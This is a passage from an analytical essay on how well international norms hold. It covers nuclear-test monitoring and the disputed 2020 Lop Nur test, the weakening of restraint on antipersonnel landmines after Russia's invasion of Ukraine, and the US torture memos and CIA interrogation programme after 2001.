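The countries that have tested least have the most to learn from new tests. A state can have some confidence in a simple fission bomb that it has never tested, as the United States had in the Hiroshima bomb. It is much harder to trust an untested "boosted" weapon, which uses a little fusion to increase the fission yield, and harder still to trust an untested two-stage thermonuclear weapon small enough for a long-range missile. India and Pakistan could use a return to testing to develop these more advanced weapons. China could add to its 45 tests, while the United States has already conducted more than a thousand. In *Experts* (Losey, 2025), the experts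 agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and get a chance to catch up.

Self-interest alone could explain why the United States observes the moratorium, because a worldwide ban preserves its lead. China's restraint is harder to explain this way, because China is expanding its arsenal quickly and has far fewer past tests to draw on, which should tempt it to resume testing. Either the consequences it expects have deterred it, or it has tested in secret.

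### How small an explosion the network can identify

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) already runs the treaty's monitoring network, with 307 of 337 planned facilities certified by February 2026. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and others detect radioactive particles and gases. CTBTO (2026) reports that the network can identify events consistent with a nuclear explosion of about 500 tons of TNT or more. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15,000 tons.

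A tester can make an underground nuclear explosion look smaller to distant instruments by setting it off inside a large cavity instead of close to the surrounding rock. With this technique, called decoupling, less of the energy becomes seismic waves. In the best result on record, a cavity in a salt dome reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. The National Academy of Sciences expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in rock.

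Suppose a country explodes a 300-ton device. Dividing its yield by each factor gives the size that it would appear to have:

| Setting | Reduction factor | Apparent yield |
|---|---|---|
| No cavity | 1 | 300 tons |
| Cavity in rock, less effective | 20 | 15 tons |
| Cavity in rock, more effective | 40 | 7.5 tons |
| Cavity in salt | 70 | About 4.3 tons |

Even without a cavity, the 300-ton explosion falls below the network's 500-ton threshold. A cavity in rock would reduce its signal to that of an explosion of about 7.5 to 15 tons, and a cavity in salt to that of one under 5 tons. The tester could still learn a good deal, because the device would explode with its full yield.

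The cavity would mainly help hide a test from more sensitive instruments nearby. At known test sites, seismologists can compare a new signal with recordings of past explosions. Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated in 2020 that this comparison could reveal underground explosions of a few tons or less. Identifying the cause of a signal is harder than detecting it, because small earthquakes and chemical explosions also shake the ground.

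In theory, muffling the blast by a factor of 20 could reduce the signal from even a 10-kiloton test to the 500-ton threshold. But the cavity would have to be enormous, because the volume needed grows roughly in proportion to the yield. The tester also could not know in advance how well the cavity would muffle the blast, and a mistake could expose the test to the whole world. Larger tests, which would help most with new strategic weapons, are therefore the hardest to hide.

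The treaty bans nuclear test explosions of any size, but the monitoring network can detect them with confidence only above 500 tons. Any numerical limit, including those proposed for AI systems, can have a similar gap between what it forbids and what outsiders can measure. The treaty allows on-site inspections at short notice, but the CTBTO can conduct them only after the treaty comes into force. The missing ratifications therefore make violations harder to prove, and opponents can cite the weak verification as a reason not to ratify.

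### The accusation about Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 the American under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno (2026), told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He alleged that China had hidden the explosion by decoupling, which muffles the seismic signal, and had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. American officials said the test took place at Lop Nur, China's old test site in Xinjiang. The State Department had voiced suspicions about activity there in 2019, but had never directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the treaty.

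China's foreign ministry called the charge groundless and a pretext for American testing. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, pointed out that the CTBTO had reported no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). That was a weak defence, because the CTBTO's monitoring network could not have identified an explosion as small as the alleged one.

The CTBTO then added that its stations had recorded two very small seismic events near Lop Nur, twelve seconds apart, at the time the United States had named. It placed them about 60 kilometres apart, though location estimates for such faint events can be badly wrong. Both were far weaker than a 500-ton explosion, and the organisation could not determine their cause with confidence from these data alone.

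NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, independently found a small signal from the region. The signal's compressional waves, which push and pull the ground along their direction of travel, were strong compared with its shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Explosions often show this pattern, but earthquakes can too, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

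American officials later put the explosion at 10 tons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). If that was its apparent yield and China had set it off in a rock cavity, the factors of 20 to 40 would imply a true yield of 200 to 400 tons, which would fit DiNanno's reference to hundreds of tons. If 10 tons was the true yield, China would have learned much less from the explosion.

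The United States may have unpublished intelligence, and satellite images show that China has resumed drilling and construction at the site. But the drilling could also be for subcritical experiments, which are legal, or for preparations to test if others do. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) reported that no other government had confirmed the charge by mid-February. In *The CTBT at 30* (October 2026), the Arms Control Association's director, Daryl Kimball, still described the accusations against China and Russia as not independently confirmed. The public evidence is compatible with a small nuclear test but does not establish that one took place.

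Even proof of a test would not show that China rejects the norm. DiNanno himself argued that China hid the explosion because it knew such tests broke its commitments. Secret violations would still make the moratorium less useful to other countries.

### Russia's withdrawal and Trump's order

Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty in November 2023 but remained a signatory and said that it would not test unless the United States did. A month earlier, President Putin had declined to say whether Russia needed new tests. The withdrawal put Russia in the same legal position as the United States but did not by itself end Russia's moratorium.

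The American challenge went further. In May 2020, Trump administration officials discussed a demonstration explosion to pressure Russia and China in arms control talks, but took no action. On 30 October 2025, hours before meeting Chinese president Xi Jinping, Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He said in a television interview that Russia and China were testing secretly.

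It was unclear what Trump had ordered. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, is responsible for testing nuclear explosives, and some people thought he meant missile tests. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, spoke of "non-critical" tests, which suggested that nothing would change. But on 31 October the United States cast the only vote against an annual UN resolution supporting the moratorium and the treaty, which it had never before opposed alone.

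Nearly a year later, Russia still said it was keeping its moratorium. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called Trump's order a direct threat to the worldwide moratorium, according to RT's *Захарова* (2026). *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any return to testing would erode decades of restraint and risk an arms race.

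The United States has meanwhile tried to improve detection. On 30 September 2026, its nuclear weapons agency set off conventional explosives with radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel and recorded the results with seismic, sound, electromagnetic and other sensors. NNSA (2026) says the experiment focused on recognising decoupled explosions like the one it believes China conducted. Better detection could make cheating riskier, though other governments may distrust evidence that only the United States can produce.

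Visits to test sites could provide evidence that both sides trust. In May 2026 France, Britain and the United States proposed that the five powers discuss ways to detect tests of any size and confirm that all of them observe the zero limit. In October CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. According to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), CNN's source said China had first raised the idea. Senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association's magazine that they had not proposed such visits. No agreement had emerged by early November.

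### Arguments about the norm itself

For most of the moratorium's history, governments argued about how it applied. Russia and the United States have disputed what "zero yield" means in practice, an argument Williams and Horschig call "applicatory contestation." The dispute over Lop Nur is about whether one event broke a rule that both sides say China accepted.

Some states also disputed the norm's validity, but these disputes were mostly peripheral. India rejected the treaty and then observed a moratorium anyway. North Korea defended its tests as an exercise of its sovereign right to self-defence. Neither country had joined the treaty or was among the five powers whose restraint mattered most.

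Trump's wording falls between the two types. Testing "on an equal basis" could mean that the norm is sound but no longer binds the United States because others have broken it. In October 2026 the American mission to the UN went further, calling the norm "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". That is a validity dispute, since it denies that there is any norm to apply. But the American position is inconsistent. At the event the mission was advertising, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw also acknowledged that all five powers had agreed to the zero limit and accused China of violating it, an accusation that has little force unless the limit still holds.

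Before these events, Williams and Horschig assessed three norms, against the spread, use and testing of nuclear weapons. They used four equally weighted indicators: how widely states accept the norm, how others respond to violations, how far states comply, and how far they have built the norm into laws and institutions. They judged the norm against testing strong but the weakest of the three. It had attracted the most active challenges, and its main treaty was not in force.

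The high score for responses to violations is based mainly on the response to North Korea, an isolated country that even its ally China was willing to punish for a time. The mild and temporary penalties for India are a better guide to what a powerful violator might face. No one has yet had to decide whether to impose sanctions on the United States for breaking the moratorium.

Williams and Horschig warn that the three norms could collapse together. They suggest that a norm cascade can also run backwards, so that a breach of one norm undermines the others. The ten tests since 1996 offer little support for this. India's tests prompted Pakistan's, but neither these tests nor North Korea's led any of the five major powers to resume testing, and no one used a nuclear weapon. An American test would threaten the moratorium more, because Russia has said it would test in response and China would gain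 both an excuse and a reason to follow.

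## Landmine restraint by states outside the ban treaty

The treaty against antipersonnel landmines came into force in 1999, unlike the nuclear test ban, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined it. Mines are cheap and easy to lay, so any infantry unit or rebel group could break a norm against them. Even so, for about twenty years most governments outside the treaty refrained from laying mines, and nearly all refrained from exporting them. That restraint has weakened since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and five European countries have left the treaty.

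### What the treaty forbids

The Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances". Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, and may not help anyone else do what the treaty forbids. An antipersonnel mine is one set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, according to *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition of charities that pushed for the treaty.

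This definition excludes mines that only a vehicle sets off and devices that soldiers detonate remotely. The same weapon can therefore be legal or illegal for a member depending on how soldiers set it up. The Russian MOB mine, for instance, is legal with a remote trigger but illegal with a tripwire. Despite such cases, the rule is close to a bright line because it depends only on whether the victim sets off the explosion.

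Most of the major military powers outside the treaty, including the five named above, accept a weaker 1996 protocol that regulates mines without banning them. It requires armies to record minefields, take precautions to protect civilians, use detectable mines, and ensure that mines scattered from aircraft or artillery destroy themselves. The protocol resembles the "some gas" rule that Schelling thought enemies could not have kept.

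Membership of the Ottawa treaty peaked at 166 states in 2025 and now stands at 162. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2026) secretariat counts 35 states outside the treaty, including the five that left. The others include Israel, Egypt, Iran, Myanmar, Vietnam and both Koreas.

### How far non-parties followed the ban

The campaign has counted the governments that lay mines since 1999. These are its findings for selected periods:

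| Period | Governments found laying antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|
| 2000–01 | At least 13 |
| 2001–02 | At least 9 |
| 2002–03 | At least 6 |
| 2004–05 | 3 (Myanmar, Nepal, Russia) |
| 2009–10 | 1 (Myanmar) |
| 2018–21 | 1 (Myanmar) |
| 2024–25 | 5 (Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Ukraine) |

The early counts include a few governments that had signed the treaty, but most of the decline came from states outside it. The counts also depend on how many wars there were and who was fighting them, so a low count does not by itself show that the norm restrained anyone. They also don't measure how many mines each government laid, and Russia alone has probably laid more since 2022 than all governments combined did in some earlier years.

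Production also fell. More than fifty states once made antipersonnel mines, and as many as forty have stopped, including Egypt, Israel and Nepal, which never joined the treaty. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines still listed twelve producers in 2025, all outside the treaty, but most were on the list only because they had not promised to stop. The four that appeared to be making or developing mines were India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea.

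Exports changed more sharply. More than thirty countries had sold antipersonnel mines before the mid-1990s. The open trade then almost disappeared, and at least nine non-parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, declared a formal halt to exports. Iran, however, has recently advertised mines for sale.

In 1999 the campaign estimated that non-parties held about 160 million antipersonnel mines, and its more recent estimates are below 50 million. This drop may overstate how many mines were destroyed, because nearly all of it comes from a revised figure for China. The campaign had long estimated China's stockpile at 110 million mines, until Chinese officials said in 2014 that the true number was under 5 million. Nobody outside China knows whether it destroyed the rest, counted them differently or never had them. Russia's stock, the largest, stood at an estimated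 26.5 million before the invasion of Ukraine. Treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

Diplomatic support also grew outside the treaty. Each year the UN General Assembly votes on a resolution urging every state to join. Votes in favour rose from 142 in 1997 to 173 in 2024, while abstentions fell from 18 to 14. Only Russia voted against the resolution in 2024. Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea sought an exception, saying they shared the treaty's humanitarian aims but could not join because of their particular security needs. Singapore voted for the resolution but came closer to disputing the norm itself by calling a blanket ban potentially counterproductive.

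### American policy since 1991

The United States is the most closely studied non-party, partly because its policy has changed with almost every president:

- In the Gulf War of 1991 American forces scattered about 118,000 mines, most of them antivehicle. This was their last large-scale use of antipersonnel mines. The only later use on record is a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002.
- In October 1992 Congress imposed a halt on exports, which later became permanent policy.
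- In 1997 the United States stopped making antipersonnel mines. In September it left the treaty negotiations after other governments refused exceptions for Korea and for American antivehicle systems that include antipersonnel mines. President Bill Clinton then set a goal of ending their use outside Korea by 2003 and finding alternatives for Korea by 2006.
- In February 2004 President George W. Bush abandoned the aim of joining. His policy allowed mines that destroy or disable themselves to be used anywhere, with no end date, and gave up long-lasting mines after 2010.
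- In June 2014 President Barack Obama ruled out making or acquiring more antipersonnel mines. According to Just Security's *U.S. Edges Landmine Treaty Path*, the government promised that it was "diligently" seeking a way to join the treaty. In September it ruled out using the mines anywhere except Korea.
- In January 2020 President Donald Trump cancelled Obama's policy and allowed production and use for future conflicts, as the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* recounts. Commanders could use mines in "exceptional circumstances". Asked what those were, a Pentagon official replied that war is exceptional.
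- In June 2022 President Joe Biden restored the limits, again with an exception for Korea.
- In November and December 2024 Biden announced two shipments of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, ending a 32-year halt on exports and contradicting his own policy.
- On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Trump had cancelled Biden's policy.

Hegseth's memo (Department of War, 2025) sets the interim rules that now apply. American forces may use antipersonnel mines anywhere, and regional commanders can approve their use without asking the president or the defence secretary. The mines must destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup feature that disables them. The department may develop and produce new mines of this kind, and will destroy old ones only if they are unsafe or no longer work.

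The memo ordered a review to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, by early March 2026. In its April *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch was still asking what the policy was. No replacement appears to have been published, and the interim rules remain in force until Hegseth signs one.

The Ottawa treaty forbids every mine that a person sets off, whereas the interim American rules forbid only those with a particular feature, "persistent" mines, and treat the others as safe enough for civilians. The argument resembles the case for precise nuclear weapons. Opponents reply that no active mine can distinguish a soldier from a child, and that self-destruct mechanisms sometimes fail. Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, has called the idea of safe mines a fallacy.

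Presidents of both parties have heard similar military advice about antipersonnel mines and reached different decisions. Hegseth wrote that mines protect defending forces from vehicles and soldiers on foot, stop units from being outflanked and channel an enemy into the line of fire. Mark Esper, defence secretary in 2020, had made the same case in almost the same words, which The Washington Times (2022) quoted when Biden tightened the rules. The newspaper also reported that the United States had no one-for-one substitute for antipersonnel mines, though a State Department official said the government was working on it.

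Presidents Bush, in 2004, and Trump, in 2020, both allowed American forces to lay antipersonnel mines again, but the forces did not resume doing so. One explanation is that the norm against mines restrained them even when policy did not. Another is that the United States was mostly fighting insurgents and wanted its own troops to move freely, so it had few occasions to lay large minefields.

The 2026 war with Iran was an ambiguous test. In March, photographs showed American-made antivehicle mines near Shiraz. CBS News could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment, but the investigative group Bellingcat noted that the United States was the only country in the war known to have this type. *Understanding Landmines*, published by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, describes this as the first major American use of mines of any kind since 1991.

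The usual cluster bomb for these mines holds 72 antivehicle and 22 antipersonnel mines. The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) noted that nobody had reported the antipersonnel type in Iran, and suggested that the air force might have removed it to reduce the risk to civilians. If so, the United States held back from using antipersonnel mines even when its rules allowed them. But the bombs could also have scattered antipersonnel mines that nobody found or reported.

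### China, India, Pakistan and Russia

China has halted exports of antipersonnel mines, votes for the yearly UN resolution and is not known to be making them, though it has not promised to stop production for good. This restraint is hard to interpret because China has had little reason to use mines for decades. It has not fought a major land war since its clashes with Vietnam in the 1970s and 1980s, in which both sides laid mines extensively.

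India and Pakistan had a strong reason to lay mines in December 2001, after gunmen attacked India's parliament and both countries moved their armies to the border. They laid one of the largest minefields since the Second World War, with India alone laying around two million mines. The mines killed or injured hundreds of soldiers and civilians before the armies cleared most of the minefield. Both governments had already halted mine exports and expressed support for an eventual ban, but neither commitment prevented this. Researchers have not found new mine-laying by either army since. The fighting between them in May 2025 was brief and relied on aircraft, missiles and drones, so it was a poor test of whether they would lay mines again.

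Russia's restraint was limited to exports even before 2022. It laid mines in Chechnya for several years from 1999, and came off the list of users only after the fighting there had died down. Since February 2022 it has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine, some of them made as recently as 2021. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines calls this the most widespread use in decades. Other governments have condemned it, but Russia was already under heavy sanctions for the invasion, so the condemnation added little pressure.

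Myanmar has been the most consistent user. Its army has laid mines every year since the campaign began tracking mine use, and has laid more since the 2021 military coup. Iran and North Korea have laid mines along their borders, apparently as much to stop people from crossing as to repel an attack.

### Explanations for the restraint

In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), Richard Price, who also traced the stigma on gas, gave an early account of how the norm against mines spread. Six charities started the campaign in October 1992. Doctors and mine clearers publicised the number of civilians being maimed, and the groups built contacts in many countries. They also attached the new rule to older ones, such as the protection of civilians and the stigma on chemical weapons. Most importantly, they shifted the burden of proof to governments, which had to explain why they needed antipersonnel mines.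 Many armies had never studied the question closely enough to answer.

Most non-parties accept that mines are a humanitarian problem but cite special circumstances for staying out, which fits this account well. The campaign also reached some armed groups that no treaty could bind. At least seventy have promised since 1997 to stop using mines. But such groups split and disappear, and no group made a new promise between January 2024 and October 2025.

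Adam Bower argued in *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017) that once most states had accepted the ban, even powerful states that had rejected it had to explain their behaviour by its standard. A government that partly accepts a rule is especially open to criticism. After the United States said it wanted to join the treaty and would use mines only in Korea, campaigners and allies could judge each decision against those statements. When Biden sent mines to Ukraine, his government called it a "limited exception", according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

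This pressure works best on leaders who want to be seen as supporting the ban, and Trump dropped the commitments that had made his predecessors vulnerable to it.

Alliances created a more practical constraint. By 2012 every NATO member except the United States belonged to the treaty, so British or Canadian troops in a joint operation could not help Americans lay antipersonnel mines. Allied governments also had to decide whether they could host American stocks. The United States removed its antipersonnel mines from Norway, Italy and Spain, but Germany, Japan and Britain held that their obligations did not cover stocks under American control. The ban made it harder for a non-party to use mines without persuading anyone that mines were wrong, though American forces could still have laid them alone.

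Sceptics give these mechanisms less credit and think governments gave up antipersonnel mines because they did not need them. *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a 1996 study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, reviewed 26 conflicts and found little evidence that the mines had decided a war, or even a battle. Campaigners used the study to argue for the ban, but it also suggests that governments would lose little of military value by accepting one. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that it had seen no evidence that American mines had caused Iraqi casualties in 1991. Some American commanders had worried that the mines would hit their own side and slow their advance. Armies also had partial substitutes in antivehicle mines, remote-controlled charges, sensors and artillery.

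The sceptics have the stronger argument about the hardest cases. India, Pakistan, Russia, Myanmar and Syria, none of them treaty members at the time, all laid mines when they faced a serious enemy on land or at their border. There is no comparable case of a non-member that badly wanted mines in a war, had them ready and did not use them because of the norm.

Low military value cannot explain everything, however. Governments also gave up exports, although selling mines earned money and did not weaken the seller's own forces. The treaty probably contributed by removing most of the customers, but the United States stopped exporting five years before anyone signed it. Finland's decision to join in 2012 is also hard to explain by low military value. It had long counted on mines to defend its border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, yet it destroyed about a million of them. It may have significantly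 weakened its defences to meet the expectations of other European countries, at a time when the threat from Russia seemed low.

### Russia's invasion and the withdrawals

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They wrote that threats to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased, and that their armies needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending the region. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to leave. Its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for changes in its surroundings. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

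The military case for leaving the treaty rests on geography and the war in Ukraine. The Baltic states are small and have little room to retreat, while Finland and Poland have long borders to defend with limited numbers of troops. Minefields can slow an attacker until reinforcements arrive. Antivehicle mines, which the treaty allows, provide much of this delay, but soldiers on foot can clear a path through them by hand unless antipersonnel mines are mixed in. In 2023 dense Russian minefields of both types helped to stop a Ukrainian counter-offensive. Russia later came to rely heavily on small groups of infantry, sometimes on motorcycles, which antivehicle mines do little to stop. Russia was already using mines, so the five governments gained no protection by keeping to the ban.

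Their own armed forces had recently disagreed that leaving the treaty was necessary. In January 2024, almost two years into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the head of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, advised against leaving. He said more modern weapons could achieve the same or a greater effect, that mines did little against mechanised and heavily armed units, and that somebody would have to watch the minefields around the clock in peacetime. In December 2024 the Estonian commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that the country could meet its military objectives without leaving. The Finnish Defence Forces had written in 2022 that they did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability.

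New evidence may have changed these assessments within months, or governments may have left for reasons beyond military need. Merilo had said only that there was "currently no need" to leave, and Finland did not publish the new review it carried out in early 2025. The withdrawals also sent a signal to Russia and to voters. They came when European governments doubted that Trump would defend them, which raised the value of any weapon they could make themselves. Finland, Lithuania and Poland all said they would produce mines.

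Opponents of the withdrawals mostly raised the harm to civilians and the precedent being set. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called the withdrawals particularly troubling, and at least 22 treaty members expressed concern, including Norway, which also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. Human Rights Watch, in *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025), urged governments to be "loud and clear" in condemning the withdrawals. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines found the public reaction relatively muted. None of the states that expressed concern threatened the five with sanctions, which would have been an unusual response to allies using a legal right to leave.

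The treaty also gained a member whose security had not improved. Lebanon had cited its security situation as an obstacle to joining since the early 2000s. It joined on 1 May 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), after mines and other leftover explosives had killed at least 167 people there between 2015 and 2024. Lebanon mainly suffers from mines and has never made or exported them, so it views them very differently from Estonia and Poland.

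### Ukraine's claimed suspension

Ukraine could not leave the treaty as the five countries did. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but a member at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. On 18 July 2025 Ukraine therefore told the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the end of its war with Russia.

The treaty has no provision for suspension, so Ukraine relied on a general rule of treaty law that a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from its obligations. It argued that it had joined trusting the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. Campaigners reply that the ban applies "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and exists mainly for wartime, so a war cannot count as such a change. They add that the general rule does not apply during armed conflict.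 Their argument from the text of the ban is stronger than this second one, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not settle what happens to treaties when fighting breaks out.

Other members rejected Ukraine's suspension of the treaty. Switzerland decided in October 2025 to object formally, and in December a meeting of treaty members affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Ukraine did not attend, and the members invited it to stay engaged and imposed no penalty.

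Signs of Ukrainian mine use had appeared before the suspension. Ukraine has been investigating reports that its forces fired antipersonnel mines into the Russian-occupied city of Izium in 2022. UN News (2025) reported indications of further use in 2024 and 2025, some of it apparently by drone, though the scale was unclear. Ukraine had also missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its Soviet-era stocks, so it still had mines available.

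Ukraine's case is formally a dispute about whether the ban applies, since the government argues that it is not bound in this war, without challenging the ban in general. But if other states accepted that argument, any member could suspend the treaty when attacked, and the treaty would protect civilians only in countries at peace. Exceptions like this stripped the submarine rule of most of its content.

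Breaches of the mine ban are also hard to trace, even when everyone agrees on what the rule means, because a blast often doesn't show who laid the mine or when. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow treaty member, of laying new mines that maimed Thai soldiers on the two countries' disputed border. Cambodia answered that the mines were left over from earlier wars. A British mine expert judged from photographs that they had been in the ground for a few months at most, but no independent investigation has settled the question. The dispute over the mines contributed to four days of fighting. Thailand condemned new mine-laying and Cambodia denied it, so the norm still had some influence on both governments.

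### The casualty figures

Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020 and about 10 percent more than in 2024. About 84 percent were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), and half of those civilians were children. Myanmar recorded 1,891 casualties and Syria 1,602.

These totals are a poor measure of whether governments respect the norm. They include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, devices made by armed groups, and mines laid decades ago. The rise in Syria followed the fall of the Assad government, when people returned home to land that was already mined. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) records only 275 casualties in Ukraine for 2025, although recent mine use has been by far the heaviest there. This is partly because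 civilians have fled the front and armies rarely publish their losses. Casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines are a better measure. They reached 1,540 in 2024, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011. The increase suggests new use by armies, though the figure also includes people hurt by old mines.

### The same rule with a higher value of violation

The wording of the ban has not changed since 1997. It was as clear to the Estonian government in 2025 as when Estonia joined in 2004, and a breach was no harder to see or trace. But governments near Russia had come to feel more threatened and to think mines would help them more. Because the rule stayed the same while these views changed, the withdrawals are more informative than a comparison of different weapons, such as gas and submarines. A clear rule did not hold these five countries once they thought breaking it would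 be valuable. The geography supports this, since the states that left all lie on or near Russia's western border, while almost all members farther away stayed.

Russia's mass use of landmines and the American shipments to Ukraine may have weakened the stigma while the threat from Russia grew, so the timing of the withdrawals alone cannot show how much each contributed. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty, perhaps because its border is short and remote, or because it had hosted the negotiations in Oslo and its reputation was more closely tied to the ban.

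The clarity of the rule may have affected how the five countries broke with it. Because the treaty forbids every antipersonnel mine, a government that wanted even a few had to leave openly, after a vote in parliament and six months' notice. It could not gradually widen exceptions, as Germany had with the submarine rule. Although all five countries have left the treaty, *Landmine Monitor 2026* does not list any of them among the governments it found laying new mines.

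## The US torture ban after 2001 and the INF Treaty

The five countries that left the mine ban did so openly, but two larger powers, the United States and Russia, broke firm written limits while insisting that they were keeping them. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States tortured prisoners without leaving the Convention against Torture. Russia built a missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty prohibited and claimed that its range fell just short of the banned range. The United States later stopped the torture and Congress tightened the law, but the INF Treaty ended in 2019 and nothing has replaced it.

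### An absolute ban with a vague term

Like the "no gas" rule, the United Nations' *Convention against Torture*, which the General Assembly adopted in 1984, allows no exceptions. Article 2 rules out any appeal to "exceptional circumstances", including war, the threat of war and other public emergencies.

The definition of torture is much less firm. Under Article 1, only "severe" pain or suffering counts, and only when a public official intentionally inflicts it, or consents to it, for a purpose such as obtaining information or punishing someone. The convention contains no measure of severity. States also promised, in weaker terms, to prevent milder abuse, which the convention calls cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. When Congress put the convention into American law, it made torture abroad a serious crime without doing the same for lesser ill-treatment. A government that wanted to treat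 prisoners harshly therefore had good reason to argue about where torture begins.

Before 2001 the United States had shown little sign of wanting to contest the ban on torture. Schmidt and Sikkink (2019) note in *Breaking the Ban?* that it helped draft the UN Convention against Torture, ratified it in 1994 and told the UN in 1999 that no exceptional circumstances could justify torture. By 2000 more than 120 countries had ratified the convention, though many of them still practiced torture.

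### The memoranda of 2002

On 1 August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the rest of the government, completed a secret memo on what counted as torture. Its lawyers argued that physical pain had to match the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure or death, and that mental suffering had to cause harm lasting months or years. They took the threshold for physical pain from a law on emergency medical benefits. A second memo of the same date approved ten techniques for one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. They included confinement in a small box, up to eleven days without sleep, and waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on the face of a strapped-down prisoner to make him feel that he is drowning.

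The lawyers did not deny that torture was forbidden, but they defined it so narrowly that the ban covered almost nothing the CIA wanted to do. Harold Koh, a law professor whom Schmidt and Sikkink quote, said the definition was narrow enough to have cleared Saddam Hussein.

The administration's lawyers also argued that the Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners in war, did not apply to the conflict in Afghanistan, and that the president had the constitutional power to authorise torture whatever the law said. The argument about presidential power went beyond interpretation, because a rule that a president can set aside is no longer absolute. Schmidt and Sikkink therefore call the American position a covert validity dispute, in which the government argued in public about how the ban applied while attacking its core in secret memos.

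*The lawyers' war* describes how US officials built an explicit legal framework after 2001 for practices such as waterboarding and sleep deprivation. The CIA had used torture during the Cold War without one. The framework can count as evidence of the ban's strength, since interrogators wanted protection from prosecution before they would act, but it also gave them the confidence to go ahead.

### The CIA programme and its exposure

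The fullest public account of the programme is the summary of a Senate Intelligence Committee report, released in December 2014. The committee found that the CIA held at least 119 prisoners and used the harsh techniques on at least 39 of them. At least 26 of the 119 did not meet the government's own standard for detention. Interrogators waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 2001 attacks, 183 times, and kept some prisoners awake for up to 180 hours. One man, Gul Rahman, died in a CIA prison in Afghanistan in November 2002, apparently of hypothermia.

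The committee also concluded that the techniques were not an effective way to get intelligence. The CIA admitted serious mistakes but replied that prisoners subjected to them had supplied valuable information. It is hard to know whether they would have supplied it without the techniques. But the decisions of 2002 depended more on what officials believed than on whether torture worked, and officials who feared another large attack believed it would help.

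The programme needed help from abroad. The Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal campaign group whose count Schmidt and Sikkink use, found that forty governments and Hong Kong helped with kidnappings, hosted secret prisons or tortured prisoners for the United States. Thirteen more let CIA flights cross their airspace or land. Even so, the programme stayed largely hidden for more than two years, and no inspector uncovered it. The Red Cross could not visit CIA prisoners until the autumn of 2006.

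Outsiders learned about American torture through leaks. In April 2004 CBS News broadcast photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a military prison in Iraq that was not part of the CIA programme. In June newspapers obtained the August 2002 memo. The Washington Post reported in November 2005 that the CIA had secret prisons in eastern Europe, and President George W. Bush admitted in September 2006 that the agency had been holding prisoners in secret.

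### Repairs in 2005, 2009 and 2015

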